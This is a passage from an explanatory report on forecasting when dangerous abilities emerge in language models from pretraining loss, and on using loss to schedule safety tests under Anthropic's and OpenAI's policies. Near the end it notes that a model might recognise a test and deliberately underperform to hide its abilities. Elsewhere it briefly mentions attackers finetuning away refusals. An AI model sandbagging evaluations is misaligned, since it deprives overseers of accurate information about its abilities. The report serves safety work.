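The 0.1-nat standard, a factor of 2.5, is narrower than the leads on MMLU and GSM8K but slightly wider than those on CoLA and CommonsenseQA. The actual errors were all within the standard, and they were smaller than the lead except on MMLU with the harsher constants. But this table includes only fits that succeeded. A forecaster still waiting for the ability to appear could not tell whether a fit would be one of these or one that missed by half a nat or more.

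### Forecasting the loss itself

Forecasting a date also requires predicting when the loss will reach the threshold. This prediction is more reliable, but only after a lot of preparation. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The law became accurate only when they used 256 combinations of training settings at each model size. With 64, it was visible but extrapolated poorly.

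Small models need so much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With too few attempts, the best loss found at each size depends largely on luck, and so does the curve fitted to those losses. The search takes little compute compared with training a large model. By Lourie and colleagues' accounting, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, and 256 runs at each of their four smallest sizes use about a third as much as one billion-parameter run. A developer can do the small runs in advance, so they need not shorten the warning.

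Extrapolating further is riskier. Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. The choice of formula has a similar effect. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the same runs from a European project. The usual formula gave an irreducible loss of 1.42 nats, while a newer one, in which the effects of model size and data interact, gave 1.03.

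The formulas with those two floors predict nearly the same increase in compute for a small drop in loss, because the one with the lower floor also has a smaller compute exponent. Under both, going from a loss of 2.2 to 2.1 takes a little under three times the compute. For a drop from 2.2 to 1.5, however, the usual formula predicts several hundred times as much compute as the newer one. A loss forecast is therefore good enough when the threshold is only a few times the current compute away, but much less trustworthy when the threshold is close to the floor. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Ajroldi and colleagues had kept out of the fit, the typical errors were 0.017 and 0.006 nats, both well below most of the threshold errors in the first table.

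### From compute to days and months

Within a single run at constant speed, compute is proportional to time. If an ability will appear on the last day of a 100-day run, a fourfold lead allows a correct forecast on day 25, 75 days ahead. A 1.9-fold lead allows one on day 53. Abilities that appear sooner give fewer days of warning. With a fourfold lead, a forecaster could predict an ability that will appear on day 40 no earlier than day 10, 30 days ahead.

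Errors grow in the same proportion. If lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes 2.5 times as much training and the ability is forecast for day 100, an error of 0.1 nats means it could appear on day 40 or need 250 days, and this run would end before then. With the constants from the earlier example, the ability could appear as early as day 15 or take more than four years.

Even these ranges may be too narrow within one run, because the model's size is fixed and only the data term can still shrink. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula implies that the last three quarters of Chinchilla's training lowered its loss by only about 0.05 nats. A forecast accurate to 0.1 nats would have been too imprecise to predict when in that period the run would reach a threshold, or whether it would reach it at all.

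Between model generations, the warning time depends on how fast developers increase training compute. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, Snell and colleagues' leads equal about 11 months on MMLU, 10 on GSM8K, 6 on CoLA and 5 on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI's thousandfold lead on HumanEval would equal a little over four years.

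That rate describes the frontier as a whole, but a single developer's models grow less evenly. If a company's next model uses ten times the compute of its last, an ability that needs four times the last model's compute will appear about 40% of the way through the new run. The warning is then the pause between the two runs plus the first 40% of the second. Better training methods shorten it further by reaching the same loss with less compute, and they may also move the threshold.

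Growth in compute could also slow, which would lengthen the warning. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that the largest models will reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, a fourfold lead would last 15 months instead of 10.

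Making the forecast takes time, which shortens the warning. Snell and colleagues' method took 13 finetuning runs per checkpoint for MMLU and 21 for CoLA, or 78 and 189 runs over all the checkpoints, not counting trial runs to choose the learning rate and other settings. Most of this work can be done early, because only the runs on the newest checkpoint have to wait until that checkpoint is available, and those can be done in parallel. If finetuning and testing took ten days, the forecast from day 25 would be ready on day 35, leaving 65 days of warning.

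### Reading an unfinished run

Checkpoints from the middle of a training run can make a model look weaker than it will soon be. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese models trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens before a final stage of question-and-answer data. Their scores improved gradually until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply, especially on GSM8K and a set of difficult reasoning problems. The learning rate fell over about the last 420 billion of the 10.5 trillion tokens, or 4%.

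Those models had probably passed the GSM8K threshold long before. But a model just short of a threshold could cross it during the same few days, after a long period with no sign of the ability in its scores.

This does not necessarily break the link between loss and ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the learning rate schedule did not shift their curves, so lowering the rate probably just moves a model along the curve faster. A forecaster then needs to know how far the loss will drop at the end of training. Ajroldi and colleagues found that no single correction works, because the drop was larger for larger models, higher learning rates and smaller batches (less text processed in each step), and it tended to grow as training went on. A forecaster who measured the drop on a small model and applied it to a large one with the same settings would predict that the large model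 reaches the threshold later than it does.

The direct remedy is to copy a checkpoint, train the copy further at a lower learning rate, and test it while the main run continues. The LLM-jp-4 team did this at three points in the first phase of training its 8-billion-parameter model. Each branch took 210 billion tokens, about 3% of that phase. At the same proportion, a branch from a 100-day run would take about three days on the same hardware. One reason to do this is that, in *EvoLM* (2025), mid-run checkpoints did worse on general tests and on mathematics than models whose whole schedule was planned for 20 billion or 40 billion tokens.

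Averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints takes much less compute than training a branch with a lowered learning rate. According to *WSM* (2025), at various points in a long run, an average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens scored about as well as such a branch. In the 25-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaged checkpoints scored higher than ordinary ones while the learning rate was constant, but the gap largely closed as the rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. Averaged checkpoints could therefore be a better basis for an emergence law than ordinary ones, but Snell and colleagues did not try them.

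### Fifty steps or 975

A forecaster could also skip the extrapolation and watch for the loss to reach a known threshold. In the two-layer models from the previous section, Howe found that this ranked the 30 runs as well as watching for the attention head that copying needs, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both. But the loss threshold typically gave 50 steps of warning, compared with 975 for the attention head, and in at least one run the loss reached the threshold 25 steps after the model could copy.

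Howe later found that copying appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning sign, which expresses the lead in the same units as Snell and colleagues' leads. If copying appeared on day 100 of a run, the head, which is the warning sign, would form on about day 84, and the loss would reach its threshold on day 99. The head gives far less notice than the emergence law did on MMLU, but a much more precise date. Before the last test, Howe set a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning sign, and all five runs fell inside it. With that range, if the head formed on day 84, copying would be expected between day 93 and day 114.

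The comparison puts loss at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Howe's rule used the point when loss reached the threshold, not a forecast of when it would. Extrapolating the loss curve would probably have helped little in these models, because learning to copy caused much of the drop in loss. In a large model trained on ordinary text, a single skill hardly changes the average loss, so a forecaster can extrapolate the curve without knowing when the model will learn that skill.

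Howe also measured false alarms, using runs in which copying could not develop. Ten of the models trained on text without repetition, and the other five had only one layer, too few for copying. None of the 15 set off the alarm, although Howe had expected the head to form in the first ten. The ten false alarms in the language that Howe built to mislead the rule came between steps 650 and 4,400. The stricter rule that removed them gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in ten other runs with the same language, in which the models could learn to copy.

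Across all of Howe's experiments, the appropriate rule for each language produced no false alarms in 33 runs without the ability, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9% given so few runs. Public checkpoints of larger models support the order of events but give little information about the timing. In OLMo 2, for example, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, and the model could copy by 21 billion.

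Snell and colleagues had no equivalent of these runs. The larger OpenLLaMA models gained the ability on all four tests, so a forecast could be wrong only by being early or late. The results therefore cannot show how often the emergence law would predict an ability that never appears. Howe points out that developers of the largest models have only one run of each and no version in which the ability is blocked. They could create such a version by removing the training text that the ability depends on, but they would have to pay for the extra run.

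## Can people who test for dangerous abilities use loss thresholds?

Developers can use loss thresholds only to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. A loss that hasn't reached a threshold is poor evidence that the model is safe, because pretraining loss doesn't capture what later training, tools and skilled users add, and because dangerous abilities are hard to score.

### Days to prepare

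Snell and colleagues want to predict emergent abilities partly because governments need time to prepare for models that could assist with biological weapons or write malicious software. Developers need time too, but sometimes get little. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the results of tests run over the previous few days on an unreleased model called Astra. The company had concluded the evening before that it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" hacking ability.

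A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at "High".

Much of the protective work came after the finding. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use in which Astra acts on its own. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by 18 August the company had also halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face contributed to these decisions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical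 level, the first to do so under OpenAI's rules.

The August announcement mentions no earlier forecast of this result, so we can't tell from this case whether a loss threshold would have predicted it. But with a few weeks' notice, OpenAI could have isolated its research systems before the model was able to attack them. It was in a better position with biology in June 2025, when it described its new safeguards while its models were still approaching the High level.

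### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once had a rule that came close to using loss to trigger tests for dangerous abilities. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to run these tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from finetuning and tools.

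Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track it. The scaling law from the previous section shows how that could work. If the old training method gives a loss of *E* + *kC*<sup>−γ</sup> at compute *C*, then between an old loss and a new one, effective compute has grown by the factor

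$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{old}} - E}{L_{\text{new}} - E}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.15, a fall in the reducible loss from 0.37 to 0.30 nats corresponds to a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a test is due. A team with a better training method might reach the same loss with only twice the actual compute. A rule based on loss would then trigger a test that a rule based on FLOPs would not.

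Scheduling tests by loss tolerates errors well. If the estimate of the floor *E* were wrong by 0.05 nats and the exponent stayed the same, the fourfold increase would look like 3.4-fold or 5.2-fold. In the previous section, an error of 0.1 nats in a forecast threshold changed the compute needed by a factor of up to 15. The schedule is less sensitive to error because it compares two losses that the developer has already measured and doesn't require knowing the loss at which the dangerous ability begins.

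The second half of the rule was harder. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model reached the danger level, and aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute. Suppose a new run reaches the compute of the last tested model on day 10, and that earlier model fell just short of setting off the warning. The next test is due on day 40, and the new model could reach the danger level on day 60 at the earliest. That leaves 20 days to finish the tests while training continues.

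To set that margin, a developer must know how much more compute separates the warning from the dangerous ability, which is the same forecasting problem that loss thresholds pose. If each 0.1-nat drop in loss takes 2.5 times the compute, a sixfold compute margin equals 0.20 nats. With the constants from the previous section's example, under which loss falls more slowly with compute, it equals 0.09 nats. An error of 0.1 nats, which Snell and colleagues would count as a success, would use up half the margin in the first case and all of it in the second.

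Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. This reasoning does not cover the case where loss thresholds matter most, in which scores give no sign of an ability until it starts to appear.

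### What the newer policies ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but tied it to performance in areas relevant to the risks. The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mixture of relevant datasets, such as code and science, and called the method an open research question. It also asked its testers to forecast informally how a model would score in the next round of tests. The second trigger was six months of improvements in finetuning and prompting, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect.

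Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer includes the fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also analyses a model separately when it releases one significantly more capable than those already assessed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger level.

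According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies like these have also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

In its first framework, OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to forecast risks as well as test for them. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the new laws, relies on tests before release. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a higher level of risk, then has experts examine the model more closely.

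Both companies define their danger levels by what a model could do alone or help a person do, not by loss. Such descriptions are hard to turn into a score to plot against loss.

### What would the score be?

A danger level usually requires more ability than a model has when it crosses a loss threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one of its danger levels at 50% success on a list of tasks a model would need to complete to survive and copy itself without human help. If a dangerous ability grew as gradually as MMLU scores did in Du and colleagues' models, a model would cross the loss threshold well before it reached the danger level, which would give testers an early warning.

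But MMLU has thousands of questions and a known chance level. Suppose a hacking test has 20 difficult challenges. A model that solves each one 5% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of failing all 20. A score of zero is compatible with a success rate as high as 14%. Repeated attempts, as in the PassUntil method, can reveal such low rates when a computer can check the results, which is often possible in hacking. Repeated attempts are much less practical for laboratory work.

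For weapons, the right comparison is with what people would achieve without the model, not with guessing. That baseline depends on who the people are. One of Anthropic's levels concerns models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

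Measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous takes experiments with people. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested comparing a group that has access to a model with a group that doesn't. With 30 people in each group, an alarming difference could easily be chance. If the model didn't help, a gap at least as large as 8 successes with it and 3 without it would still arise about 18% of the time. Each experiment would also give only one point on the curve relating loss to ability. Snell and colleagues needed dozens of finetuning runs to estimate a single threshold, and that many experiments would be impractical with human volunteers.

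Human help also makes it harder to set a loss threshold for tasks with several stages. A model that can carry out only four of the five stages of an attack scores zero on the whole task, but someone who can do the fifth stage could still succeed with its help. The model therefore becomes dangerous in that person's hands at a higher loss than the loss at which it first succeeds alone. Testing each stage separately avoids this problem, but each stage may then have its own threshold, and the one that matters depends on the attacker's skills.

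The definitions of dangerous abilities also change. In 2025, Anthropic's higher level for weapons covered models that could substantially help the programmes of moderately resourced states. Since a revision in May 2026, it has covered models that could replace rare experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, in a well-funded team developing a new weapon. A loss threshold measured for the old definition would not carry over to the new one.

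Even direct tests can leave it unclear whether a model has an ability. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Forecasters can't estimate a loss threshold by fitting a bent line to judgements like these.

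### What later training adds

Pretraining loss is measured before most of the training that makes a model useful. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and to reason, often by reinforcement learning, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a system for running code. How much these steps improve performance varies greatly from task to task.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below. This estimate is more useful to safety testers than an average, because the danger comes from the best available training recipe.

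Models that had only been pretrained were already close to this upper limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on difficult math problems and on following instructions. Recalling facts about pathogens probably resembles MMLU-Pro, while planning an attack on a computer network is probably more like the math and instruction-following tests. If so, a threshold measured on pretrained models would be more informative about dangerous knowledge than about hacking.

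The upper limit also stayed fairly stable over time on four of the six tests, but in mathematics it kept rising for models with the same pretraining compute. Better pretraining data may explain part of the rise, and a suitable measure of loss could reflect that part, but not gains from better methods of later training. Someone can apply today's methods to a model that finished pretraining two years ago, and its pretraining loss will stay the same. Anthropic's old six-month trigger accounted for this possibility, but a trigger based only on loss would not.

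One result is more encouraging for judging a model by its pretraining. The upper limit rose consistently with compute, whereas the pretrained models' own scores often fell from one model to a larger one. Zhang and colleagues, who did not test loss, conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the raw score after pretraining. Accounting for compute made the limit moderately more accurate. When they applied their curves to later models, the share falling below the curve missed the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a limit that ignored compute.

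*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* examined whether loss predicts test performance in 18 reasoning models from six families, all of which had been trained further after pretraining. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web pages poorly predicted how they ranked on six hard tests of science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation for competitive programming was 0.25.

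This result counts against outsiders using loss to compare finished models, but it is less relevant to a developer. The team measured loss after post-training, which can change how well a model predicts web pages. The models were also trained on different text, so they didn't meet the conditions under which equal loss implies equal ability. Within one developer's series of models, the loss at the end of pretraining might predict ability much better.

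Using more relevant text was not enough to fix the ranking, since a weighted loss on expert solutions to the test problems reached only 0.33. Combining many measures of how well a model predicts an expert's solution did work, reaching 0.81. However, fitting that combination required known scores on other tests, and it ranks models without showing where an ability begins. For a dangerous task, experts would also have to write out solutions, and the resulting collection of worked attacks would need protection.

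### One model, many attackers

Since finetuning moves a threshold to a higher loss, the threshold for a prompted model can give false reassurance. Suppose an ability appears at 1.8 nats with prompting and at 2.0 nats after finetuning. A model with a loss of 1.9 would fail every test that relied on prompts, yet someone with access to its parameters could train it to succeed. At 2.5 times the compute for each 0.1-nat drop in loss, reaching 2.0 nats takes about a sixth of the compute needed to reach 1.8. That difference is as large as the entire margin Anthropic once aimed for.

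Anthropic's 2023 policy accounted for such an attacker by counting a model as dangerous if extra training could bring out the ability for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. If cost is proportional to compute, 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run is enough to finetune a model with 100 billion parameters on about 170 billion tokens. The policy also warned that an attacker could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals within that budget.

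Snell and colleagues' emergence law could in principle give the threshold for any amount of finetuning data. A safety tester would use the amount an attacker might have, instead of the few examples in a prompt. But the formula can't be right for unlimited data, because the threshold it predicts keeps rising as the data grows. In the earlier section's invented example, the version of the law with *α* = 2 predicts a threshold of 3.7 nats for a million questions, a loss that even very small models reach.

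For a model that already exists, the tester can skip the formula and finetune the model on the dangerous task. A serious finetuning effort that fails is better evidence of safety than a flat score from prompting. The forecast is useful only for models that nobody has trained yet. How hard a tester should try depends on who will have access to the model. An attacker can finetune it freely if the developer publishes its parameters or a thief copies them, but has fewer options if the developer keeps them secure and controls how people use the model.

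### When the dangerous text is missing

A developer can also try to prevent an ability by removing dangerous text from the training data. This would barely change general loss, because one narrow subject contributes so little to the average. Two models could therefore have nearly the same loss even if only one had learned hazardous virology.

A threshold from the unfiltered model would set off a false alarm for the filtered one, which does little harm if it only leads to a test. Missing a dangerous ability is more serious. A developer who adds a large amount of material on computer security to the training data might produce a model that is good at hacking, even though earlier models with the same loss were harmless.

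Measuring loss on the dangerous subject itself would show both changes, and Anthropic's 2025 plan to use relevant datasets was a step toward this. But that loss would reflect only what the model has learned so far. Someone could finetune the filtered model on the missing text or give it a search tool that finds the text. A high loss on virology papers is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the model can read those papers while it works.

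### Using loss to schedule tests

Loss is most useful when testers can compare a new model with one that already has the dangerous ability. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if one of its models needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, Anthropic would compare any new model with that one during pretraining and pause if the new model reached the same effective compute. This comparison needs no extrapolation, and because both models come from the same developer, their training text and architecture may be similar enough to make it fair.

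Stopping at the older model's final loss may still be late, because the ability may have appeared earlier in that model's training. To find out, the developer could give each of the older model's saved checkpoints the same later training and test them. The loss at which the ability first appears would then be a measured threshold for the next model in the series, and it would already reflect the effects of the same tools and finetuning. This would be expensive, and a change in the training recipe could make the threshold obsolete. The method also can't help with the first model to gain an ability, as Astra was at OpenAI.

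Loss has an advantage over tests of the finished model, because the model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The lowest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's framework includes models that may deliberately underperform when told to. It is harder to see how a model could keep its pretraining loss artificially high, since every step of pretraining adjusts the model to lower that loss.

Loss could also help testers use their time better. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Measuring loss takes almost no effort, so a developer could monitor it continuously and save the thorough tests until effective compute has grown substantially. Finished models would still need regular tests because post-training methods keep improving.

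A reasonable rule is to test a model earlier if its loss is low, but never to postpone a test because its loss is high, since a model with a loss above the threshold can still be past a danger level. OpenAI is similarly cautious with other evidence. It regards the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it has treated models as past a danger level when it could not rule that out.
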